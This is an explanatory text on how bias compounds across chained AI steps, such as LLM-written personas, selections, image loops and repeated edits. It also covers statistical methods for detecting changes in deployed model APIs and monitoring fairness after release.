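*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proved that a system made of fair components can be unfair. The paper mostly uses a definition called individual fairness. Each task has a measure, from 0 to 1, of how different any two people are for the purposes of that task. A rule is fair if the gap between any two people's chances of a "yes" is never larger than the difference between them, so two people who are identical for the task must have the same chance.

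Their main theorem concerns two tasks that compete for the same person, such as two advertisers with one space on a web page. If both measures are nontrivial, there are rules for the two tasks that are fair separately but unfair in combination, no matter how the system settles ties.

For example, take two people who are equally qualified for a job, but the first is more likely to buy groceries. The job advertiser bids for each of them 60% of the time. The grocery advertiser bids for the first 70% of the time and for the second 20%, which is fair given how likely each is to buy, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first person then sees the job advert 0.3 × 60%, or 18%, of the time, and the second sees it 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. Neither advertiser treated them unfairly, but the first person sees the job advert 30 percentage points less often than the second.

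Dwork and Ilvento prove only that some combinations of fair rules fail. They also give a remedy, which is to choose one of the tasks at random and run only that task's rule. If each task is equally likely to be chosen, both people would see the job advert 30% of the time. However, the space would stay empty more often, 35% of the time instead of 12% for the first person.

A simple chain of tasks is less of a problem in theory than competing adverts, which aren't a chain. When a system applies fair rules for the same task one after another, the unfairness grows only gradually. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that this no longer holds when a later step depends on who else is still being considered, because two steps can then produce any amount of unfairness.

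A company could divide its applicants into ten teams, hire one team at random, and later promote everyone it hired if they were team A and no one otherwise. Everyone has the same chance of being hired, and members of the same team always get the same treatment, so both steps are fair by the usual tests. But an applicant in team A is certain to be promoted once hired, while an equally good applicant in team B has no chance.

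The same paper gives a less contrived example, in which a company places each minority recruit on a team with a more experienced mentor, then promotes the best performer on each team. The company may mean well, but the recruits lose out to their mentors. The other candidates can also affect the outcome when a language model chooses from a list, because the model reads the whole list before it picks anyone. A character's chance of becoming the lead can depend on the other 49 characters, and if it does, the multiplication in the publisher's example no longer holds.

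Dwork and colleagues also point out that the size of a gap depends on whom the evaluator counts. Suppose two similar people each have a 10% chance of being hired, and once hired, one has a 95% chance of promotion and the other 5%. Their overall chances of promotion are 9.5% and 0.5%, so the gap is 9 points among applicants but 90 points among people who were hired. It makes sense to report both, since the gap among applicants reflects the whole chain and the gap among hires reflects only its last step.

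### Who gets the criminal record

Generating the Los Angeles personas was the first step of a two-step chain. Janowicz and colleagues then gave each list of about 50 invented residents to GPT-4o in a fresh session, so the model had no access to the session in which it had written the list. They told the model that these residents of greater Los Angeles were characters for a future book, then asked which of them had a criminal record, because the book was to be a crime story.

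White people made up less than 6% of the characters that GPT-4o chose. Chatbots generally refuse racially loaded questions, as Janowicz and colleagues note, but neither of these requests is racially loaded. Asking for a representative list of residents is harmless, and a crime story needs characters with a troubled past.

The researchers decline to call the result racial bias. They point to biases in crime statistics and say they didn't account for other attributes, such as age, or isolate race as the cause. They add that the wording of the prompt may have contributed.

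They compared the chosen characters with arrests by the Los Angeles police before the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison shows whether the book's criminals resemble the people the police arrest, but the two groups differ in several ways unrelated to the model. Arrests are events, so one person can count several times, and many arrests never lead to a criminal record. The city police also cover only part of greater Los Angeles.

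The persona pool is the better baseline for the second step, because it contains exactly the people GPT-4o could choose from. White people made up 26.8% of the pool and less than 6% of those chosen. The model therefore gave White characters a record at no more than about 17% of the rate for everyone else, far below four fifths.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many characters GPT-4o chose. If it chose 40 and two were White, only about one in 2,000 random draws from the pool would include two or fewer White characters. If it chose 17 and one was White, about one in 28 draws would include one or none. The choices within a list may also depend on one another, which would weaken the evidence further.

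Comparing the results with the pool of personas also separates the effects of the two steps. About 20% of the personas from the first step were Black, compared with under 8% of the county's residents, so a model that assigned criminal records at random would still have given about 20% of them to Black characters. A comparison with population or arrest data alone would mix this excess from the first step with whatever the second step added.

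### Swapping the attributes

Neither baseline can show why GPT-4o chose so few White characters. The persona lists included names, occupations, ages and places of residence as well as ethnicity, and the model may have responded to any of these. A follow-up could separate them by applying the name swaps of the hiring tests to whole lists:

1. Take one of the lists and shuffle the ethnicities among its characters, moving each name with its ethnicity and swapping only between people of the same gender. Leave every age, occupation and address in place.
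2. Shuffle the order of the list too, since a model may favour characters near the top.
3. Give the list to a fresh session with the original request, and record who gets a criminal record.
4. Repeat with many shuffles of every list, and compare how often the same 40-year-old electrician from the same suburb gets a record under each ethnicity.
5. Repeat the whole test with ethnicities fixed and occupations shuffled, then with addresses shuffled.
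6. Ask for something unrelated to crime, such as which characters have won a cookery prize, to check whether the model avoids White characters in general.

If GPT-4o picks five characters from each list, 200 shuffled lists will give 1,000 picks. That is enough to estimate the share of picks that are White to within about three percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the picks within a list are related.

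Even if the shuffle shows that ethnicity has no direct effect, the chain could still be skewed. In an invented example, the first step gives manual jobs to 60% of Hispanic characters and 20% of White ones. The second step assigns criminal records based only on occupation, to 15% of manual workers and 3% of everyone else. As a result, 10.2% of Hispanic characters and 5.4% of White ones have a criminal record. A swap test would correctly show that ethnicity does not directly affect the second step, but readers of the book would still see criminal records at nearly twice the rate among Hispanic characters. This happens because the first step links ethnicity to occupation and the second links occupation to crime.

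### Elections among invented voters

The same thing can happen when researchers use invented people to predict opinions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open language models and tested them on more than 500 questions. They drew 1,000 people per state using U.S. Census Bureau data on how age, sex, race and state occur together, then let a language model add more and more detail.

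| Type of persona | What the language model writes |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing |
| Objective table | Income, education, occupation and similar facts, chosen from fixed categories |
| Subjective table | The above, plus open-ended attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences |
| Descriptive | A free-form description of the person |

In the last step, a model read each persona and chose the answer that best fit the persona. In simulations of the 2024 presidential election, the personas with no model-written content came closest to the real result. Each further level of detail moved the vote to the left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. The Republican candidate, Donald Trump, actually won 31 of the 50 states.

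The map with the clean sweep comes from one setup, in which Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted on their behalf. Li and colleagues also had each model vote on behalf of personas that the other models had written, and concluded that the bias isn't specific to one model. They found a similar drift for the 2016 and 2020 elections, although the models had presumably seen those results in training. They tried several voting prompts that encouraged neutrality or discouraged stereotypes, but none made a substantial difference.

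The forced-choice format may explain some of the sweep, because it can turn a slight preference into a large majority. That could easily flip a close state, but it is a less convincing explanation for Wyoming, where Trump won about 72% of the vote.

The personas themselves are a likelier explanation. Li and colleagues found that the descriptions became more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more. The free-form descriptions often used words like "love", "proud" and "community", but lacked terms for hardship. The additional detail also affected choices that have little to do with elections. Personas with more model-written content were more likely to choose an expensive but environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The researchers had no real answers to compare these choices with, so they could measure the drift between types of persona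 but not tell which type is closest to the public.

Every type of persona started from the same census data, so checking age, sex, race and state would have found nothing wrong. An evaluator would have had to check the attributes the model added. Political affiliation is an obvious one to count, because labeling a persona "Democrat" largely determines its vote in the later election step.

### Turning pictures into text and back

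Chains can also lose information, which the next model replaces with its defaults. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) passed photographs through a loop of two models. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, summarised what the person in a photograph was doing or feeling in at most 50 to 60 words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then drew a new picture from the description. One collection of photographs showed everyday scenes and the other showed close-up faces.

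| | Original photographs | After one loop |
|---|---|---|
| Music and dance scenes: women | 22.80% | 66.24% |
| Music and dance scenes: younger people | 33.05% | 85.78% |
| Happy faces: women | 59.14% | 91.96% |
| Happy faces: Asian people | 16.37% | 0.65% |
| Happy faces: Black people | 8.18% | 19.73% |

The descriptions explain much of this. Most said "person" or "they" even when the photograph clearly showed a man or a woman, and few mentioned age or ethnicity. Stable Diffusion therefore filled in these details about the dancer, even though avoiding assumptions about gender in the descriptions seems like a good safeguard.

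In this loop, most of the change seems to come in the first pass. In smaller tests, Dogan and colleagues found that further rounds changed the pictures and descriptions very little, so they ran only one loop for each photograph in the main experiment. The publisher's selections, in contrast, push the share a little further each time. If the description drops the person's gender, the new picture can't depend much on the gender in the old one. An evaluator could test this by running the loop once with photographs of women and once with photographs of men. If both sets of outputs contain about two thirds women, the original mix has no influence.

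The drift didn't always follow stereotypes. Women's share of the sports pictures roughly doubled, from about 9% to 20%. But LLaVA's success at recognising the activity improved more for men, widening the gap between men and women from 4.0 to 8.4 points.

The measurements have some problems. The original photographs came with labels from the collections, while LLaVA labelled the generated pictures, so some of the change could come from switching labellers. This can't easily explain the music and dance result, because LLaVA would have had to label more than half of the men as women. Labelling the original photographs with LLaVA too would show whether the switch affected the results. Dogan and colleagues also give the same two percentages for women in happy everyday scenes as for happy faces, but their counts for the everyday scenes imply about 50% and 77%. The percentages in the table fit the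 close-up faces much better.

### Five edits in a row

A simple count reveals the shift in the picture loop, but some changes are harder to count. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues used five families of open models to edit pictures to make them represent life in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States. They gave the same instruction five times in a row, for example to show modern clothing in Kenya. People from each country then rated the starting picture and the first, third and fifth edits for image quality and cultural representation.

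The ratings fell sharply for most combinations of model and country. CLIPScore, an automatic measure based on CLIP, stayed flat or rose slightly, so a developer who used it to check each edit would have seen no reason to stop editing.

The ratings are an average of scores for image quality and cultural representation, so some of the fall may come from the blurring and distortion that build up over repeated edits. But Seo and colleagues also saw cultural problems in a related test, in which models converted pictures from one country's style to another's. The models often relied on superficial signals such as new colours, and tended to turn scenes from other countries into paintings while keeping American ones photorealistic.

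Their alternative measure looks up background information on Wikipedia, generates yes-or-no questions from it, and has another model answer them about the picture. It agreed with people's choice of the best of the four pictures 73.8% of the time and of the worst 83.7%, where guessing would give 25%. These results are promising but easy to overrate. If people usually prefer the unedited picture and dislike the fifth edit, any score that falls with every edit would often agree with them, even if it detected nothing about culture. A fairer test would compare pictures edited the same number of times.

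### Finding the step responsible

Testing only the finished output would catch all of these shifts, but it wouldn't show which step to fix. Testing only the steps could miss how they combine. An evaluator can do both with one procedure:

1. List every step, including any in which ordinary software filters or sorts the results, and save what each one produces.
2. Choose the reference distribution and categories before running anything.
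3. Run the whole chain many times, with the same session settings as the product. A model that can still see its earlier answers may choose differently from one in a fresh session.
4. Count the groups after every step. For selections, also record the share of each group that gets through.
5. Replace one step at a time with reference data and run the rest as usual. Census-based people can replace a model's personas, and a random draw of the same size can replace a selection.
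6. Compare the final shares with those of the unchanged chain.

For the publisher's characters, the results would look like this:

| Step replaced | Men among the leads |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| Pool, with one that is half men | 59.0% |
| Shortlist, with a random draw | 59.5% |
| Choice of leads, with a random draw | 59.5% |
| All three | 50.0% |

The three single replacements reduce the share by 4.8, 4.3 and 4.3 points. These reductions add up to almost the full 13.8-point shift, which suggests that the steps act roughly independently and that the publisher would have to fix all three.

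The crime-story example with manual workers would give a very different pattern. Breaking the link between ethnicity and occupation in the first step would remove the whole gap, and so would choosing the criminals at random in the second. The two reductions would add up to twice the original gap, a clear sign that the steps depend on each other. The publisher would only need to fix one of them. But real occupations also differ between ethnic groups, so replacing the personas with census data would remove only the part of the gap that came from the model exaggerating those differences.

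Replacing one step at a time in a four-step chain requires testing five versions, including the original, while testing every combination requires 16. The shorter test is usually enough, and the evaluator can add combinations if the single replacements don't account for the whole shift. The evaluator also has to rerun the chain whenever a developer changes any step, since the other steps may respond unexpectedly to the new input.

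### Starting from real people

When the personas are the problem, the most direct remedy is to draw them from population data instead of having a model write them. Sampling individual census records, with names removed, is better than combining separate totals for age, income and so on, because combining totals can produce people who earn $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. Li and colleagues' result supports this approach, since the personas drawn straight from census data gave the most realistic elections. But a census doesn't record whether someone trusts the news or likes musicals, so researchers ask models to fill in the rest.

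*MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes those missing attributes from published research. It uses GPT-5.2 to extract variables and relationships from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of people. For a given question, it finds the relevant studies, picks a few attributes that link demographics to the outcome, and assigns values to each persona statistically. For belief in misinformation, one such attribute is the tendency to reflect before answering. No model has to write each persona, so generating a whole population costs less than $0.50.

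They matched each persona to a real survey respondent and compared the method with three others: demographics alone, demographics with a model-written life story, and demographics with attributes the model chose. The first three rows below show the average error in scores on a test of telling real headlines from fake, on a scale of 0 to 1. The last three show how far the distribution of answers about reducing income differences was from the real one, on a five-point scale. Lower is better for both.

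| | Demographics only | With life story | With model's attributes | MetaPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: GPT-5.2 | 0.248 | 0.303 | 0.255 | 0.118 |
| Headlines: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.151 | 0.171 | 0.149 | 0.034 |
| Headlines: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.257 | 0.045 |
| Income: GPT-5.2 | 0.583 | 0.627 | 0.570 | 0.642 |
| Income: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.416 | 0.444 | 0.360 | 0.524 |
| Income: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.630 | 0.371 | 0.774 | 0.364 |

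MetaPersona reduced the error on headlines by more than half with every model. On income, it was the worst of the four methods with two models and the best with the third. It also did well on a third task, predicting software developers' attitudes to AI tools. With GPT-5.2, it scored 0.320 on a measure of agreement with individual respondents, compared with 0.073 for the best alternative, though 0.320 is still far below the maximum of 1. The life stories made results worse with GPT-5.2 and Claude but better with DeepSeek, so model-written detail isn't always harmful.

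Ye and colleagues describe the work as in progress, and one important part remains untested. Their system is meant to draw its people from census records when no survey exists, but all three tests took the demographics from the survey respondents. The evidence also still depends partly on model judgements. Most abstracts report only the direction of a relationship, so GPT-5.2 estimated its strength. It also supplied the rough shape of each attribute's distribution.

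A company testing a health chatbot may care most about rare users with extreme views, whom a representative sample of 25 people would probably miss. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated search to improve a program that writes personas, rewarding it for covering as many combinations of attitudes as possible. On questionnaires the search hadn't used, the program's personas covered 82% of the possible range, compared with 73% for a sample from Nemotron Personas, a collection based on American demographic statistics.

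Paglieri and colleagues argue that anyone who needs realistic shares of each opinion can resample from the wider range of personas afterwards. This works only if the researcher already knows the right shares, and a survey about a new product is usually meant to find them out. The personas are a sensible choice for finding failures, but the number who dislike a product does not estimate how many customers will.

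Better personas also can't fix a later step. For the picture loop, Dogan and colleagues suggest passing demographic attributes along explicitly and monitoring each group's share so someone can intervene when it drifts, but they didn't test either idea. In the crime story, ordinary software could choose the characters with criminal records at random from the list and leave the model to write the plot. That would remove any skew from the selection, but the publisher would still have to count what happens in the finished stories, such as which of those characters go back to prison.

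## Measuring again after release

All these tests measure a product as it was on the day of testing. The publisher's tool could pass in September and produce a different mix of doctors in October because the developer replaced the model, someone edited the hidden instructions, or a new group of teachers started using it.

A new model can change the outputs a great deal. In tests by Janowicz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave Brazil as its answer 190 times out of 200, while GPT-5 did so only 4 times. A travel company that had told its software to steer away from Brazil would have been correcting a fault that the new version didn't have.

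A chatbot's hidden instructions can change even when its model does not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Faulty servers can also change a chatbot's outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded its Claude models' answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

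### Comparing two versions

Developers retire old models, so an evaluator has to prepare the comparison while the first version is still available:

1. Fix a set of prompts, along with the categories and the reference distribution. Record the date, the temperature, any instructions and the exact version name.
2. Send each prompt many times in fresh sessions, and store the complete outputs as well as their labels.
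3. When the version changes, send the same prompts with the same settings.
4. Label the old and new outputs together, in random order, with the same attribute classifier. Otherwise an update to the classifier could look like a change in the model.
5. Compare the two sets with a two-sample test, which shows whether chance could plausibly explain the difference.

A permutation test is a simple choice for the last step. The evaluator computes the total variation distance between the versions for each prompt and averages the distances. They then shuffle the version labels among the outputs for each prompt, recompute the average, and repeat several thousand times. If 1% of the shuffles give an average distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01. The shuffles also show how large a distance chance alone tends to produce.

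For the country question, the distance between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is at least 0.93, which no realistic number of shuffles would produce. Most updates will have smaller effects, and a test with too few outputs will miss them.

### How many outputs to collect

Suppose women make up 40% of the doctors from the old version, and the evaluator wants to notice a fall to 30%. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happened. The second figure is the test's power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of independent outputs needed from each version is about

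n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350.

| Women's share falls from 40% to | Outputs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80 |
| 30% | 350 |
| 35% | 1,470 |
| 38% | 9,300 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many requests. The change in Brazil's share is so large that five requests to each version would be enough to detect it about 95% of the time. If the outputs come in lists, like the Los Angeles personas, the evaluator has to multiply these numbers by the variance inflation factor.

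A large stored baseline reduces the number of new outputs needed for later checks. With 2,000 outputs saved from the old version, the evaluator needs only about 180 from the new one to detect the fall from 40% to 30%. However, any chance error in the baseline affects every later comparison. If the true share of women was 40% but the saved outputs happened to contain 42%, a new version that still produced 40% would appear to have lost two points.

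### False alarms from repeated testing

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable once a year but not once a week. If nothing changes and the 52 weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A team that investigates several false alarms may well start to ignore real alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each weekly test then needs a p-value below about 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm during the year stays at or below 5%, even if the tests share a baseline. Detecting the fall from 40% to 30% now takes a larger sample, about 770 outputs per version instead of 350. Every measure counts as a test, so an evaluator who tracks ten groups each week has to divide the 5% by 520.

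*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, which lets the evaluator check after every batch. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and makes a series of bets that the new version differs from the old one. If the versions are the same, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore report a difference on reaching $20, however many times they have checked.

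For the pictures of doctors, the evaluator could compare one picture from each version at a time. If only the old version's picture shows a woman, the money grows by 20%, and if only the new version's does, it shrinks by 20%. Otherwise it stays the same. If the model has not changed, gains and losses are equally likely. If women's share has fallen from 40% to 30%, the money grows in 28% of pairs and shrinks in 18%. Reaching $20 then takes roughly 275 pairs on average, though it could take several hundred more.

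Richter and colleagues' version works on any score between 0 and 1, and a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet. They used a toxicity score to test it on three open models that they had trained further to remove safety behaviour. It detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time within 2,000 outputs, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The evaluator can also set a tolerance so that small differences don't trigger an alarm. This is useful because nearly every update changes something, and a publisher may not care if women's share moves from 40% to 39%.

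### Changes that nobody announces

The weekly tests are worthwhile because providers can change a model without telling its users. Many businesses use models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider's computers. The provider may train the model further or quantize it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save money.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test that compares whole replies without sorting them into categories. The test lines up two replies and counts the positions at which they match. Suppose two replies from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, but two from different samples match at 8. The test statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8. It would be about zero if the samples came from the same model.

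With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization. The test could detect further training on code even from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so an update meant for one kind of task may change the answers to others.

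In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 endpoints for Llama models, each one provider's copy of one model. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. These results don't show that any endpoint changed over time, but the same test can check for that by comparing an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

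Later work has questioned the test's reliability. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. It also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, so an alarm doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues, which compares each reply from the provider with about 100 from a copy of the model on the evaluator's own computer. An evaluator can run a copy of Llama, but not of a closed model such as GPT-5.

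Two newer methods use a single token. The first, by Chauvin and colleagues, sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some APIs report. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares their averages. They tested it on 290 altered copies of five small models. The AUC in the table is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, and guessing would give 0.5.

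| | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these probabilities. The second method, B3IT, therefore uses only the answers. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, such as Japan and Canada in GPT-5.1's answers. At a temperature of zero, a tiny change in the model can break such a tie and make one answer disappear, so the brittleness that makes a default hard to measure helps to detect the change.

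B3IT saves 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then collects three new answers to each at every check. On a larger set of altered models, it reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing did better than in the first comparison, reaching an AUC of 0.88 at a temperature of zero, but cost $67. These AUCs come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and they are not detection rates, which depend on the alarm threshold the evaluator chooses.

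Both groups also monitored real endpoints. The probability method flagged 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints over more than four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. B3IT found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight, in which Together AI had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different one twice the size. The rest may be real, but no provider has confirmed them. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

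None of these alarms shows whether the model now draws fewer women or names fewer countries, so they are best used as an inexpensive trigger for a new count. The publisher could check for changes every hour and repeat its count of doctors only when an alarm sounds, or on a fixed date if none does. It needs the fixed date because a provider could recognise the monitoring requests and keep answering them the same way, and because a change in the users wouldn't trigger any alarm.

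### Private chats under different names

Developers can test a model on real user requests. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT subscribers to study whether a user's name affected the answers. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and had access to it in about 15% of chats at the time.

The researchers took the first message of each chat, removed personal details, and had a model answer it for four imaginary users, two with typically female names and two with typically male ones. Pairing each answer to a woman with each answer to a man gave four pairs per message. GPT-4o then read each pair and judged whether the difference fitted a harmful stereotype, so people didn't have to look through private chats.

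Chance can produce pairs of answers that look like stereotypes. One user asked for "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT took to mean either education or engineering. If both names get each meaning half the time, a quarter of the pairs will have education for the woman's name and engineering for the man's, and another quarter will have the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero in this case. They also gave GPT-4o the answers without showing which belonged to which name. When they had included that information, GPT-4o labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the names.

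All the models tested had a net rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1% on a random sample of chats. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that uses rewards. Post-training therefore appears to reduce this kind of bias, even though it tends to narrow the range of answers.

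The gender results are the most trustworthy, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating on a sample of 50 pairs. For comparisons between Hispanic and White names, the correlation was only 0.34, so the low rates for race are weaker evidence.

The study measures differences between users, so it can't detect defaults that are the same for everyone. A model that draws a male doctor for every user would score zero. The study also can't detect the effects of what different groups ask for or how they write, because it pairs both names with the same prompt. The researchers used only first messages, since a different first answer might have led the user to reply differently. The 66 tasks they analysed separately cover about a third of prompts. They couldn't tell how the differences affected people's lives.

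This test replayed real requests rather than counting the answers users received. But a developer can repeat it for every new version, and OpenAI says it added internal evaluations as a result. Outsiders can't reproduce the results without the private chats, though the researchers published instructions for simulating named users through the API. Eloundou and colleagues also mention a study by Tamkin and colleagues (2024) that took a similar approach to analysing how people use Anthropic's Claude. That study didn't focus on bias, but it suggests other developers could run the same kind of test on their own traffic.

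### Separating the model from its users

A fixed set of prompts can reveal changes in the model but not in what people ask. Live traffic reflects both. In the publisher's case, 80% of the teachers' requests were short, and women made up 26% of the doctors. Suppose an update raises women's share for short requests from 20% to 30%, and meanwhile short requests rise to 90% of the total.

| Women among the doctors | Old mix of requests | New mix of requests |
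|---|---|---|
| Old model | 26% | 23% |
| New model | 34% | 32% |

A developer who looked only at live traffic would see a rise from 26% to 32% and underestimate the effect of the update. An evaluator who reused the old prompts would find a rise of 8 points, which correctly measures the change in the model but is larger than the rise the teachers experienced. To fill in the whole table, the publisher has to save its results separately for long and short requests and record how common each type is. It can then calculate the old model's figure for the new mix even after the old model is gone.

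This works only for types of request that the publisher has already tested. If teachers begin asking for doctors in comic strips, the publisher will need new prompts. A random sample of requests every few months would show when requests have changed in this way.

### More than 200 safety evaluations

Few published tests have looked at a system in use. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, identified three gaps:

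- Modality: most evaluations covered only text. They found four for audio and none for video.
- Risk: several kinds of harm had few evaluations or none. Even among the 95 that dealt with representation and toxicity, 23% measured bias through links between occupations and two genders, and few looked at traits such as age, religion or disability.
- Context: most evaluations examined a model's outputs in isolation. Few studied how people interact with a system or what effects it has on society.

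The counts are nearly three years old and cover only publications in English, so they don't describe the field today. For example, researchers have since published many more tests of generated pictures. The context gap is harder to close because a new set of prompts isn't enough. Suppose a teacher who asks the publisher's tool for a picture of a doctor gets four to choose from, two of women and two of men, and teachers choose a man 70% of the time. The model's outputs match the target exactly, but women make up only 30% of the doctors that children see. The publisher could discover this only by studying the teachers' choices.

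Rauh and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from fields that study people, such as interviews, observation and long-term studies. They also call for continuous monitoring after release, with a quick way for people to report harm and for developers to fix or suspend a system. A monthly count would document a problem, but developers would still need a way to correct it.

### Who can run which test

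No single organisation can do all of this, because each has access to different information.

| | Can see | Can test | Can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Outputs for its own prompts | Differences between versions, unannounced changes | Real requests, hidden instructions |
| Model developer | Traffic, instructions, every version | Replays of real requests, shares in live outputs | What people do with an output after they copy it |
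| Company using the model | Its own requests and finished products | Shares in what it publishes | Changes the developer makes |

An outside evaluator who tests through an API may also be testing a different system from the consumer app, which adds its own instructions and may give the model the user's name. The developer has better data, but it is judging its own product, and outsiders largely have to trust its figures.

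Sharing totals would solve part of the problem without exposing private chats. If a developer disclosed how its traffic divides among types of request, an outside evaluator could weight its own results to match. The publisher could share a count of the doctors in the exercises that schools print, which neither the developer nor the evaluator can get from the model.
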